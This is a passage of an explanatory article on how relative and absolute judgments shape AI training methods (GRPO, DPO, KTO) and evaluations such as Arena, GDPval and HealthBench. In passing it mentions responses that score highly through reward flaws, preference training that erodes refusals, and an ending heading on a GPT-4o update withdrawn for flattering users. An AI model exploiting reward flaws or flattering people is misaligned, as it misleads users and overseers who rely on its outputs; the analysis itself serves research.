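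This training raised average accuracy on RewardBench by up to 5.4 percentage points over standard methods, with gains of up to 13.2 points on safety and 7.2 on reasoning. The reward models also chose better responses in best-of-N sampling over a range of N. The range matters because larger samples are more likely to contain an unusual response that scores highly through a flaw in the reward.

Crome starts from a rubric, but its training data consist entirely of wins, losses and ties between answers. If two answers about painkillers are paired with a question about the French Revolution, both are useless, and a rubric used directly as a reward would give them zero. Crome labels the pair a tie, which trains the reward model only to score the two answers equally. The model could do that by giving both a high score.

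## What training does when every sampled response fails

A reward model whose zero point separates acceptable from unacceptable responses, or a rubric that gives dangerous replies no marks, can identify a response as unacceptable, but this helps only if the training rule uses that information. The usual rules for learning from rewards and preference pairs compare responses with each other, so they can reinforce an unacceptable response if the alternatives are worse.

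### Scoring each response against its group

Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a standard method for training models on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. *NGRPO* (Nan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes GRPO's four steps in full.

1. The language model generates a group of responses to one prompt, typically between 4 and 16.
2. A program, a reward model or an AI judge gives each response a reward.
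3. The trainer turns each reward into a group-relative advantage, which is (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.
4. An update makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. Limits on the size of each step, and a penalty for drifting from the starting model, keep the changes small.

PPO, an older method, trains a second network to predict the reward that responses to a prompt will usually get. GRPO instead uses the average reward of the group of responses sampled for that prompt, which takes much less computing.

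Suppose four replies to the painkiller question all overstate the dose. Their rewards are 0.10, 0.12, 0.15 and 0.23, and the developer considers any reward below 0.5 unacceptable. The mean is 0.15 and the standard deviation is about 0.05.

| Reward | Group-relative advantage | Reward minus the bar |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −1.01 | −0.40 |
| 0.12 | −0.61 | −0.38 |
| 0.15 | 0.00 | −0.35 |
| 0.23 | +1.62 | −0.27 |

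GRPO makes the last reply more likely, although it is still an overdose. The advantages would be the same if every reward were 0.6 higher, so that all four replies passed. They would also be the same if the gaps between the rewards were a tenth of their size, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which shrinks with them. A lone correct answer with a reward of 1, among three wrong ones with rewards of 0, gets an advantage of +1.73, only slightly more than the least bad overdose gets. Some versions of GRPO don't divide by the standard deviation. The last reply's advantage is then +0.08, which still makes it more likely, but less strongly.

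### Putting a floor under the average

In *CoRPO*, Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect while training a small model, Qwen3-8B, to rate two answers to a problem, one right and one wrong. The model received a positive reward for rating the right answer higher, −1 for rating the two equally or the wrong one somewhat higher, and −2 for rating the wrong one much higher. In a batch from early in training, 18 per cent of the responses were failures with a positive advantage. In one group the average reward was −1.125, so a response that rated the faulty program somewhat higher received a reward of −1 but an advantage of +0.125.

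The proposed method subtracts the group mean or the minimum acceptable reward, whichever is higher, from each response's reward. For the four overdoses, the higher value is the minimum, 0.5, so all four advantages are negative. Once the group mean rises above the minimum, the method goes back to subtracting the mean, which scores acceptable responses relative to each other.

The results are mixed. After training on programming problems, the model with the floor judged mathematics answers correctly 61.7 per cent of the time, against 60.2 per cent for GRPO, but it did worse on programming, with 65.5 per cent against 67.1. After training on mathematics, GRPO was 1.5 points better on mathematics, and the two methods were almost level on programming.

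The model trained with GRPO also learned faster. Halfway through training on programming, it judged 87.0 per cent of the hard programming problems correctly in at least one of 16 attempts, compared with 75.6 per cent for the model with the floor. By the end of training, the figures were 81.7 and 80.9 per cent. This fits the main argument for relative signals, that rewarding the least bad response can lead towards acceptable ones. A model that never states the right dose might get there in steps if the trainer keeps favouring replies that overstate it by less. But the rewards have to reflect how close each reply is to an acceptable answer. If the reply that scored 0.23 did so because it was politer, more training in that direction would make replies politer without correcting the dose.

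### Groups that give no signal at all

With pass-or-fail rewards, four failures all score 0, so the mean and every advantage are 0 and the model learns nothing from the group. The advantages are also 0 when all four pass. If each response has a chance p of passing, the probability that a group of G responses will either all pass or all fail is p^G + (1 − p)^G, which is 32 per cent for p = 0.25 and G = 4.

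Uniform groups can be much more common than that in real training, because a model answers some prompts correctly almost every time and others almost never. Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, found that in one training run all four answers were wrong in 55 per cent of groups and all four were right in 14 per cent, so 69 per cent of groups were uniform.

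One experiment with Qwen3.5-9B compared GRPO's group-mean centring with a fixed reference, which gives every right answer an advantage of +1 and every wrong answer −1. Before training, the model scored 25.5 per cent on the test, a set of grade-school mathematics problems called GSM8K.

| | Groups of four | Groups of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Group-mean centring | 28.4% | 81.7% |
| Fixed reference | 73.8% | 85.8% |

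The figures are averages over seven training runs, or five for the fixed reference with groups of eight. Doubling the group size removed most of the gap because larger groups more often contain both right and wrong answers.

The 45-point difference probably overstates how much the fixed reference improved the model's mathematics. In a second test, on 200 of the same problems with some randomness in the answers, the untrained model scored 81.4 per cent, compared with 85.3 after training with group-mean centring and 93.2 after training with the fixed reference. Nie and colleagues don't explain why the untrained model did so much better in this test than in the main one. If it could already solve most of the problems, some of the gain in the main test must come from something other than better mathematics, such as giving the answer in the expected form. The advantage also disappeared on MATH-500,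 a harder set. With groups of eight, the fixed reference averaged 29.3 per cent over three runs that ranged from 21.4 to 43.4, and group-mean centring averaged 32.3.

### What the group average is for

A fixed reference lowers the probability of all four wrong answers but doesn't identify a better one. Nie and colleagues prove that, on average, this still makes right answers more likely, because the probability taken from wrong answers is redistributed among other answers, including right ones. The effect depends on the model already having some chance of success. Qwen3.5-2B, a smaller model, scored 17.4 per cent both before and after training with the fixed reference.

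*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) restates a much older justification for subtracting the group mean. If each reward depends only on its own response, subtracting the mean makes the updates less noisy without changing their average direction. The same is true of subtracting a fixed bar, as long as the trainer doesn't also divide by the standard deviation. In the painkiller example, if the four overdoses were equally likely and the only replies the model could give, subtracting 0.5 and subtracting 0.15 would produce the same update. The last reply would become more likely even when the trainer subtracts 0.5, because it would be pushed down less than the others. The bar makes a difference to a single update because the model can also give replies it didn't sample, and some of the probability can go to those.

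Group-mean centring makes no update when every response in a group gets the same score, but it loses nothing on average because the mixed groups make up for it. Training takes a limited number of noisy steps, however, and the fixed reference and the group mean add noise in different situations. When a model gets 90 per cent of answers right, the fixed reference raises the probability of nearly every response at full strength, although there is little left to learn.

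Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* that the group average is a misleading baseline on hard and easy prompts. If the model answers a prompt correctly 10 per cent of the time, a right answer beats its expected reward by 0.9. But in groups of four that contain both right and wrong answers, a right answer gets an average advantage of only 0.68, before any division by the standard deviation. A wrong answer should get −0.10 and gets −0.28. On easy prompts the errors are reversed, and wrong answers get too small a penalty. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the errors average out once groups with all right or all wrong answers are included. Their remedy gives hard prompts more weight, and they report better results on five mathematics benchmarks. These results may be stronger evidence for the value of practising on hard problems than for a fault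 in GRPO's average direction.

Gao and colleagues themselves are concerned with rewards that depend on the rest of the group. Suppose an AI judge compares the four replies with each other, and each reply's reward is the share of the others that it beats. These rewards always average one half, whether the replies are excellent or dangerous, so the developer can't tell from the average whether training has improved the model.

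### Other ways to learn from failed groups

Nan and colleagues add an imaginary perfect response to every group when they calculate the mean and standard deviation. If four failures score 0 and the imaginary response scores 1, the mean is 0.2 and each failure gets an advantage of −0.5. The imaginary response is a fixed reference point at the top of the scale, but it doesn't enforce the bar of 0.5. If the best of the four overdose replies scored 0.45 instead of 0.23, the mean including the imaginary response would be 0.36, and that reply would again get a positive advantage despite being below the bar.

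On the 2025 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, their method solved 10.9 per cent of the problems at the first attempt, compared with 10.0 per cent for GRPO. With 256 attempts, the figures were 60 and 53 per cent, a difference of two problems out of 30. They also warn against giving every failure a fixed penalty. When they used −1 for wrong answers and +0.1 for right ones, training sometimes collapsed, and the risk grew as the penalty increased relative to the reward. Nie and colleagues used penalties and rewards of equal size and report no collapse, though their results varied widely between runs.

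When the first few answers to a prompt are all wrong, *EFRame* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) samples about 20 more with extra randomness. It keeps any correct answers and discards the rest, usually more than 95 per cent of the new samples. This gives the model a correct example to learn from, but only if it can produce one.

### When brevity decides

Developers often add a small penalty for length, because long reasoning uses more compute. When every answer in a group is wrong, this penalty may be the only thing that makes their rewards differ. Suppose four wrong answers are 1,000, 1,200, 1,500 and 2,300 words long, and each loses a little reward per word. GRPO gives the shortest an advantage of +1.01 and the longest −1.62, so the model learns to give shorter wrong answers. Making the penalty a hundred times smaller doesn't change these advantages, because GRPO divides by the standard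 deviation of the rewards, which shrinks by the same factor.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, trained a small model on mathematics with a brevity bonus for right answers and length penalties of three sizes for wrong ones. All three runs collapsed. With the smallest penalty, accuracy fell from 88.8 to 65.8 per cent, and the average answer shrank from 5,553 tokens to 901. However, one of two runs without any penalty on wrong answers also collapsed, so this is weak evidence that the penalty caused the collapses. If every run had an even chance of collapsing, all three penalized runs would collapse one time in eight. The paper's printed formula also penalizes short wrong answers more than long ones, while its analysis assumes the reverse.

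The 2025 paper *Your Models Have Thought Enough* reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter model became more accurate and more concise when only correct answers could earn the length reward.

Scoring answers against the group average can also penalize acceptable ones. *Think Twice* (2026), a technical report on the Metis-1.6 model, describes a reward of 1 for short correct answers, 0.5 for long correct ones and 0 for wrong ones. In a group of eight with three short correct answers, three long correct ones and two wrong ones, the average is 0.56, so every long correct answer gets a negative advantage. When half the correct answers are short, this happens whenever more than two-thirds of all the answers are correct. The developers stopped the advantage of a correct answer from falling below zero, which puts an absolute limit on a relative score.

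### Groups of unsafe responses

Almost all of these results come from mathematics and programming, and they may not carry over to safety. A program can check a sum, but whether a reply is harmful is usually decided by an AI judge, which makes mistakes. The right answer to a hard mathematics problem may be very hard to find, but a refusal is short, easy to produce and acceptable for most harmful requests. A fixed penalty for unsafe replies might therefore work quickly, but it might also teach the model to refuse harmless requests.

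Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* that a model may answer some harmful prompts unsafely every time, which leaves no contrast between safe and unsafe replies to learn from. During training, they therefore add an instruction telling the model to refuse harmful requests, so that more of the sampled replies are safe, and they remove the instruction for testing.

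Researchers compared GRPO with their own method on VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model that gave unsafe responses to 15.4 per cent of harmful test prompts before this training. The figure was 15.2 per cent after GRPO and 9.9 per cent after their method, which makes random changes to the model's weights and keeps those that raise the reward. The difference may not be due to the methods alone, because they used different training prompts and different amounts of sampling, with only one training run each. The researchers also didn't measure how many groups of sampled responses were entirely unsafe.

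The reward grades harmfulness from 1 to 5, so a group of entirely unsafe responses can still produce a training signal, though not necessarily a good one. If three replies help fully with a harmful request and get the worst grade, while a fourth leaves out a detail and scores one grade better, GRPO gives the fourth an advantage of +1.73. This moves the model toward safety only if leaving out details eventually leads to refusing.

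### When the preferred response becomes less likely

Direct preference optimization (DPO) has no group and no separate reward model, but it also trains on a difference. For each response, take the change in its log-probability since the start of training. With σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) and a constant β that sets the strength of the preference:

loss = −log σ(β × (change for preferred response − change for rejected response))

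The loss is the same whether the preferred response's log-probability rises by 3 and the rejected one's rises by 1, or the preferred one's falls by 1 and the rejected one's falls by 3, because the difference is 2 in both cases. In the second case, both responses have become less likely, and the probability they lost has moved to other responses.

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) studied which answers become more likely when the preferred answer becomes less likely. In their simplest experiment, they used one prompt to train models to prefer the answer "No" to "Never". In OLMo-1B, a small open model, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" became much more likely. The model represents "No" and "Never" in similar ways, so making "Never" less likely also makes "No" less likely. The remaining effect of training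 is along the direction in which the two words differ, and an answer with the opposite meaning can lie in that direction.

The researchers then tried to use DPO to make two chatbots refuse unsafe requests more often, but the refusal rate dropped from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent for Gemma-2B-IT. For more than 70 per cent of the prompts, both responses in the pair were refusals, so training penalised one acceptable response in favour of another. The refusal rate also dropped when the researchers trained only on pairs of refusals, and when they trained only on pairs with no refusals.

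Training on only the 5 per cent of pairs whose responses the model represented least similarly worked best. Those pairs more often contained one refusal and one non-refusal, and so one acceptable response and one unacceptable one. Adding a term that trains the model to imitate the preferred response also prevented the drop, but raised refusal rates less.

These models are old, and the preferred response's probability doesn't always fall, nor is a fall always harmful. Razin and colleagues call it benign when the probability moves to an equally good response. Later researchers have found milder versions. *ACPO* (2026) reports a test on models that handle images and text, in which the preferred response's score rose, then declined to about +2, while the rejected one's fell to −25. Since these scores start at zero, the preferred response was still more likely than before training. *Displacement-Resistant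 Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) proposes a variant of DPO that reduced the problem in its experiments. It also proves a condition that any such variant must meet, though meeting it doesn't guarantee success.

Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model with an imitation term like the one Razin and colleagues tested. The preferred responses stayed about as likely as before, and more than 96 per cent of the growing gap between preferred and rejected responses came from making the rejected ones less likely. Accuracy hardly changed for extracting details from financial filings but fell by 30 points for sorting questions into five categories. Yuan didn't run the training without the imitation term and included no safety tasks, so the cause of the fall is uncertain.

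### Labels for single responses

Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains on single responses labelled desirable or undesirable. Let r be the change in the response's log-probability since the start of training, and let z be an estimate of how far the model has moved overall. Training increases σ(β(r − z)) for desirable responses and σ(β(z − r)) for undesirable ones. Both curves flatten, so a response already far on the correct side of z has little further effect.

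The value z measures how much the model has changed, not the quality of its responses, so the standard comes entirely from the labels. If a pharmacist marks all four overdoses undesirable, KTO trains the model to make all four less likely, whereas DPO would make some of them less likely relative to others. If both responses to a harmful request are refusals, a rater can mark both desirable, and nothing in KTO's objective pushes the model away from either. A developer who makes the labels by splitting up comparisons loses this benefit, because the better of two overdoses would be labeled desirable.

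KTO may have a problem similar to DPO's, in which lowering the probability of an undesirable response also lowers that of a similar desirable one. Razin and colleagues list KTO among the methods they had not tested for this. If every response in a batch is undesirable, the batch also contains no example for the model to imitate.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, examined training that uses only undesirable responses, which developers use to remove private or harmful material from a model. They found that lowering the probability of those responses consistently moved the model towards its eventual replies at each stage of training. In DPO, lowering the probability of the rejected response had this effect only late in training and only on prompts from a different dataset, and in GRPO the effect was never stable. Training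 only on bad responses can therefore steer a model, but it steers the model towards replies that were already likely. These may also be bad, so if the next most likely answer about the painkiller is a different overdose, someone has to label that answer as well.

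## Rankings and fixed quality bars applied to the same AI systems

A few evaluations of finished models collect both relative and absolute judgments of the same outputs. The largest is Arena, a public website formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. Anyone can enter a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for either answer, a tie or "both are bad". The site then reveals the models' names.

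### What Arena does with a vote

Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model to turn the votes into scores, according to its *FAQ*. The model needs a winner, so Arena needs a rule for ties. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) describes Arena as counting a tie as half a win for each side. In an online discussion titled *Human level representation?*, a user quoted scoring code that counted "Both are bad" votes the same way. That discussion dates from when the leaderboard used Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players.

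Here is the effect of that convention on 100 invented votes for each of two pairs of models:

| | A is better | B is better | Tie | Both are bad | A's share, with half wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | 40 | 20 | 40 | 0 | 60% |
| Second pair | 40 | 20 | 0 | 40 | 60% |

Model A leads by about 70 points in both rows, on a scale where a 400-point gap means odds of ten to one. Voters rejected both answers 40 times in the second row and never in the first, but the scoring rule discarded that information.

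Counting rejections as half wins also means that scores can change when voters' standards change. Suppose A wins 80 votes out of 100 and B wins 20, so A leads by about 240 points. If voters become stricter and a quarter of each model's wins turn into "both are bad", A has 60 wins, B has 15 and 25 votes count as draws. A's share falls to 72.5 per cent and its lead to about 170 points, although A still wins four in five of the votes that pick a winner.

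Arena scores, like other Bradley-Terry scores, have no natural zero point. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* fixes the score of Mixtral 8x7B, an older open-weight model, at 1114 in its charts so that scores from different months are comparable. Mixtral wasn't chosen for being barely adequate, so its score doesn't mark the minimum acceptable quality.

### What a draw reveals

In chess, a draw is evidence that two players are about equally strong, so a rating system moves their ratings closer together. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) questions whether this holds for chatbots. If a user asks for the capital of France, a strong model and a weak one will both be right, so the draw is better evidence that the question is easy than that the models are equally strong.

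They tested this on three sets of Arena votes, covering text chat, web search and questions about images. Draws made up 30 to 40 per cent of each set. They went through the votes in order, predicting each result from the current ratings and then updating the ratings. When they skipped the updates for draws, the predictions became more accurate by 0.5 to 3 per cent in relative terms, depending on the rating system, even though draws were still among the results to be predicted. Skipping updates for the same number of randomly chosen votes did not produce such a gain.

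Tang and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 score 3,000 prompts from 0 to 5 for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 37 per cent more likely than average for the easiest prompts and 35 per cent more likely for the most objective ones. The gap between the two models' ratings made almost no difference, except that draws were slightly rarer among the most unequal pairs.

The gains in accuracy are small, but a more important limitation for acceptability is that the study treats "tie" and "both are bad" as one outcome. Very easy prompts should produce ties between good answers, and very hard ones should produce pairs of failures. If harder prompts led to more "both are bad" votes and fewer ties, the two effects could cancel, and difficulty would seem to have no effect above the lowest level. Analyzing the two outcomes separately would test this.

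Draws carry some information about the models. Bakshi and colleagues found that two versions of the same model drew in 44 per cent of votes and unrelated models in 35 per cent, and closeness in score didn't fully explain the difference. But when voters picked a winner between related models, they favoured the stronger one more often than the scores implied. Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7 per cent of such votes, while their results against other models implied 60.3 per cent. A draw can therefore mean that the two answers were alike, that the question was easy, or that neither answer was useful.

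### Harsher verdicts on unchanged models

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, counted the two kinds of draw separately in about 1.8 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. Ties made up 18.7 per cent of the votes and "both are bad" made up 17.0 per cent. The models improved so much over those 15 months that a typical model from the last month would be expected to score 78 per cent against one from the first. But voters rejected both answers 19.4 per cent of the time at the start and 20.6 per cent at the end.

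To find out why, Chen and colleagues looked at 1.26 million votes comparing models that had not changed, because they were dated versions or had public weights. Within the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Fourteen pairs had plenty of votes in both 2023 and 2024, and the share rose in all of them, from 15.5 to 23.3 per cent on average.

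The relative verdicts were steadier. In 2024, when voters cast 92 per cent of these votes, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner did not change, while rejections rose by 1.91 points a month. This share was less steady in 2023, falling by as much as 9.4 points in the early months, when there were few votes and few models.

A shift to harder questions doesn't seem to explain the rise. It was almost as large after the researchers controlled for language, topic and seven measures of difficulty, and it was 1.30 points a month on easy English prompts. The researchers couldn't compare verdicts on identical prompts because the data contain no text. Changes to the website or to how companies ran the models don't seem to explain the rise either, though estimates that allow for changes to the voting page range from 1.03 to 2.61 points a month.

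The voters themselves appear to have changed. Among people who voted over at least a month, rejections rose by 1.90 points a month, so the cause wasn't simply that lenient voters left and strict ones arrived. Newcomers in 2024 were also more likely to reject a given pair on their first vote than newcomers in 2023. Chen and colleagues suggest that people judge each answer against all the AI they have used, so their standard rises as the technology improves. The data fit this, but they don't record what else the voters had used. Voters may also have become better at spotting errors, which would produce the same votes without any change in what they considered acceptable.

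Under Rho and Lee's formula for rejecting every response, a rise in rejections from 15.5 to 23.3 per cent corresponds to an increase of about 0.5 in the value of rejecting, relative to the answers. Voters who would once have accepted a response half the time would then accept it only 38 per cent of the time. If a developer pooled acceptability labels from both periods, the same response could be labelled acceptable in one period and unacceptable in the other.

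Chen and colleagues propose using battles between unchanged models to correct for drift in rejection rates. Suppose voters reject 20 per cent of a model's battles in January and 26 per cent in June. If rejections rose by 5 points over the same months in battles between other, unchanged models, only the remaining 1 point can be due to the model. They tested this on 18 models, estimating the drift for each from battles that did not include it. The correction reduced the average rise in rejections from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month.

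The correction converts later votes to an earlier standard, much as equating carries a passing score from one exam to the next. The earlier standard is what Arena's users happened to expect in 2023. A company that wants to know whether customers are satisfied now should probably not correct for the drift. Chen and colleagues recommend reporting both the corrected and uncorrected figures.

### Fewer rejections among the strongest models

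More recent figures show voters rejecting both answers less often. In *What Do Models Still Suck At?* (2026), Peter Gostev of Arena looked only at battles between the 25 highest-ranked models. Voters rejected both answers in 17 to 20 per cent of these battles before models with explicit reasoning appeared, about 12 per cent after OpenAI released the first of them, o1, and about 9 per cent in the latest period. For web search, where users judge answers built from online sources, *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025) reports a rate of 11.4 per cent across 5,103 single-question battles.

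The fall that Gostev found is compatible with the rise that Chen and colleagues found, because the fall concerns the best models available at each time and the rise concerns models that stayed the same. If voters kept getting stricter after August 2024, the fall understates how much the best models improved. Nobody has yet published the same analysis of unchanged pairs for later years.

When voters reject both answers in 9 per cent of battles, each model's failure rate depends on how often the two fail on the same prompts. If the models are equally good, each fails 30 per cent of the time if their failures are independent (0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09), or 9 per cent if they always fail together. The true rate is probably in between, since the same prompts tend to be hard for both models. Some voters also pick the less bad of two bad answers, which would make the real failure rate higher than this estimate.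 Asking voters to judge each answer separately would measure each model's failure rate directly.

Progress was uneven across subjects. For software prompts that Arena classes as expert-level, the rejection rate fell from 23.5 per cent in the second quarter of 2024 to 13 per cent in the first quarter of 2026. The rate for mathematics started at 25 to 27 per cent and fell a great deal, while the rates for medicine, finance and law fell less. Gostev warns that users' prompts and expectations changed over the period, so these are not repeated measurements on one test.

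A change in how Arena collects votes will complicate later comparisons. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), since May 2026 the leaderboards have included votes from ordinary chats that the site turns into battles partway through. Arena drops these votes when the user skips, so every remaining vote is a choice of A or B. If such votes made up a third of the total and users rejected both answers in 12 per cent of the rest, the overall rejection rate would be 8 per cent even if no model had improved.

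Arena has also begun to score how often models working as agents fail in specific ways, and these scores also depend on which cases it counts. Until September 2026, its steerability score measured only whether a model fixed a mistake after a user corrected it. A model that made no mistakes got no credit, so Arena now scores every conversation turn it can judge.

### What volunteers' votes can establish

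Arena's voters are unpaid volunteers who use their own prompts. LMArena argues that this makes their votes sincere, but it also means the votes come from people who enjoy comparing chatbots. If the rejection rate among these voters is 9 per cent, the rate among hospital patients or accountants could be higher or lower, and collecting more votes from the same group would not show which.

A comparison between models in the same month resembles a randomised experiment, because Arena chooses which two models a voter sees and the voter doesn't know which they are. This gives the relative results an advantage over the absolute trends, which compare months with different voters, prompts and available models. Arena also shows new and highly ranked models more often, so the overall rejection rate can fall just because good models appear in more battles. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*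 (2026) explains that Arena reweights the votes to allow for uneven sampling when it calculates scores, but a raw rejection rate would need its own adjustment.

Model rankings are less reliable than they appear on a leaderboard. In one case described in The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*, removing two votes out of tens of thousands changed which model ranked first. In an analysis of 55,000 votes, *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) found that if one vote in ten was careless, two of the three models tested could move by five places. Careless voting also affects absolute figures. If a tenth of voters click one of the four buttons at random and the rest reject 9 per cent of pairs, the recorded rejection rate is 10.6 per cent.

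Companies' choices about what to submit also distort the rankings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private versions on Arena before releasing Llama 4. A company that tests many versions and publishes only the best score benefits from luck as well as quality. The researchers, several of whom work for Cohere, which also submits models, demonstrated this by entering two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Under its April 2026 policy, Arena still allows private tests of several versions, but marks a newly released model's score as preliminary until enough fresh votes arrive.

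### Accepted projects and preferred deliverables

Two evaluations from autumn 2025 applied both fixed quality bars and rankings to paid work. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index from 240 real freelance projects, such as product animations, architectural drawings and simple games. Each project included the client's brief and the freelancer's delivered work. Evaluators compared an AI agent's attempt with the freelancer's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects accepted. Evaluators also compared the agents' attempts with each other to give each agent an Elo score, with the freelancers' work set at 1,000.

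In the first results, from October 2025, automation rates ranged from 2.5 per cent for Manus, the best agent, to 0.8 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the lowest. Those rates amount to six projects and two, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The Elo scores separated the agents more clearly because they also used the hundreds of attempts that no client would have accepted. From the Elo scores alone, a buyer would learn which agent was best but not that it failed on 39 projects out of 40. The automation rate counts an animation with one wrong colour and an empty file as equal failures, so a researcher who saw only that rate might conclude that the agents were all alike, or miss a year of steady improvement that had not yet produced acceptable work.

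OpenAI's GDPval used professionals' own work as the bar. Experienced professionals in 44 occupations supplied tasks from their jobs, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan, which took an expert about seven hours on average. Other experts then compared an AI model's version with the professional's, without knowing which was which. Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the first results. The experts judged its work as good as the professional's or better in 47.6 per cent of comparisons. By December 2025 OpenAI was reporting 70.9 per cent for GPT-5.2.

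Since the professional's work is well above the minimum, losing to it doesn't make a deliverable unacceptable. OpenAI therefore had experts grade how serious the failures were in GPT-5's losing deliverables. They rated about half of these acceptable but subpar, somewhat more than a quarter bad, and about 3 per cent catastrophic. GPT-5 had lost about 61 per cent of its comparisons, so if the graded failures were typical, about 18 per cent of all its work was bad or catastrophic. A model that lost equally often but did serious damage each time would have had the same win rate.

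The severity grades do not cover deliverables that beat or matched the professional's, which counted as successes. The professional could also have made a mistake, and both could have missed the same problem. Grading the severity of errors in these deliverables as well would show how often that happened.

The gap between 2.5 and 47.6 per cent in the same season comes partly from differences in the tasks. GDPval's tasks were self-contained and mostly called for documents, spreadsheets and slides, while the Remote Labor Index included longer projects with video, sound and three-dimensional models. All these systems are now several generations old, so the figures illustrate how the measures behave but are a poor guide to what AI can do today.

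### GPT-4's bar exam

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had scored around the top tenth of candidates on a simulated bar exam. The score was 298 out of 400 on the older Uniform Bar Examination. Eric Martínez, in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024), kept that score and changed the comparison group:

| Compared with | Percentile, whole exam | Percentile, essays |
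|---|---|---|
| February candidates in Illinois | about 90th | |
| July candidates | below 69th | about 48th |
| People taking the exam for the first time | about 62nd | about 42nd |
| People who passed | about 48th | about 15th |

The February figure was flattering because many February candidates had already failed the exam the previous July. Each percentile correctly describes its own group, but the announcement led readers to assume a typical group of candidates.

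These percentiles don't affect whether GPT-4 passed. No state using that exam required more than 270, so 298 was enough in all of them, provided the score was right. Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice result but questioned the essay marks, because the graders had not followed bar examiners' procedures. The written part counts for 200 of the 400 points, and GPT-4 would have failed in the strictest states only if its written score was more than 28 points too high. That would be a large error, but nobody can say exactly how large the error was unless trained graders mark the essays among those of real candidates.

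Even a correctly marked pass on the bar exam would mean less for a model than for a person, because the passing score is a prediction about people. Law graduates who can answer the exam's questions can usually also do things it doesn't test, such as noticing that a client has left out something important. A language model can score as well as a good graduate and still have a fault that hardly any graduate has, such as inventing a court case. States also require most candidates to have a law degree and pass a character check, and they can discipline a lawyer who harms clients. A model's mistake about the law can also reach more people than a lawyer's, because the model can repeat it to thousands of users on the same day.

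A developer could still use an exam's passing score as a minimum, since a model that fails on basic legal knowledge is unlikely to give good legal advice. To treat the score as sufficient, the developer would need evidence that models that pass also do the work competently. The studies that support the score for people can't provide that evidence.

### Percentages without a passing score

Benchmarks with written rubrics are more like exams than Arena is. OpenAI's HealthBench, released in May 2025, contains 5,000 conversations about health, with criteria written by 262 doctors. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, and an AI judge decides which ones a reply meets. The score is the points earned as a share of the positive points available. OpenAI's o3, the best model in the first results, scored 60 per cent. HealthBench does not set a passing score, so this result doesn't establish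 whether o3 was fit to advise patients.

*L2-Bench* (Edgell, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well models plan and assess English lessons, uses the same kind of formula. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 85.5 per cent overall, while large models scored 70 to 73 per cent on the harder tasks. The 221 teachers and other practitioners asked about the content rated the tasks 4.42 out of 5 for authenticity and the criteria 4.18 out of 5 for adequacy. These ratings are evidence that the benchmark measures the right things, but they don't establish what percentage is good enough for a classroom.

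Both benchmarks use compensatory scoring, so a dangerous reply can score as well as a safe one even when dangerous advice loses points. Suppose the rubric for the painkiller question gives 10 points for the correct maximum dose, 8 for naming people who should take less, 7 for saying when to see a doctor and 5 for clarity, and deducts 10 for recommending an overdose. A reply that recommends an overdose but does everything else well earns 8 + 7 + 5 − 10 = 10 points out of 30, or 33 per cent. A confusing reply that gives only the correct dose earns the same score, so no cutoff could pass one and fail the other.

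Two models with the same average score can also differ in how often they fail. One might score 60 per cent on every question, while the other answers three-fifths of them perfectly and the rest uselessly. The first might suit a doctor who checks and completes each reply, but the second might be dangerous for a patient who can't tell the good replies from the bad. Publishing the distribution of scores and the share of replies that fail any essential criterion would distinguish the two.

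Arena, the Remote Labor Index, GDPval and HealthBench all drew on human judgement, but none used the kind of formal standard-setting panel that licensing bodies convene. Arena let each voter set the bar. The Remote Labor Index asked evaluators to imagine a reasonable client, and GDPval used one professional's work on each task as the bar.

Methods for running such a panel already exist. With the Body of Work method, for example, doctors would sort complete replies by whether a patient could safely act on them. The panel would first have to agree on how people would use the system, because a reply that is adequate as a draft for a nurse may be inadequate for a patient reading it alone.

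## Fixed and relative safety bars in decisions to release models

The most consequential pass-or-fail decision developers make is whether to release a model. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, after users in a trial had responded well to it. The company withdrew the update within days because the updated model flattered people.

### The GPT-4o update

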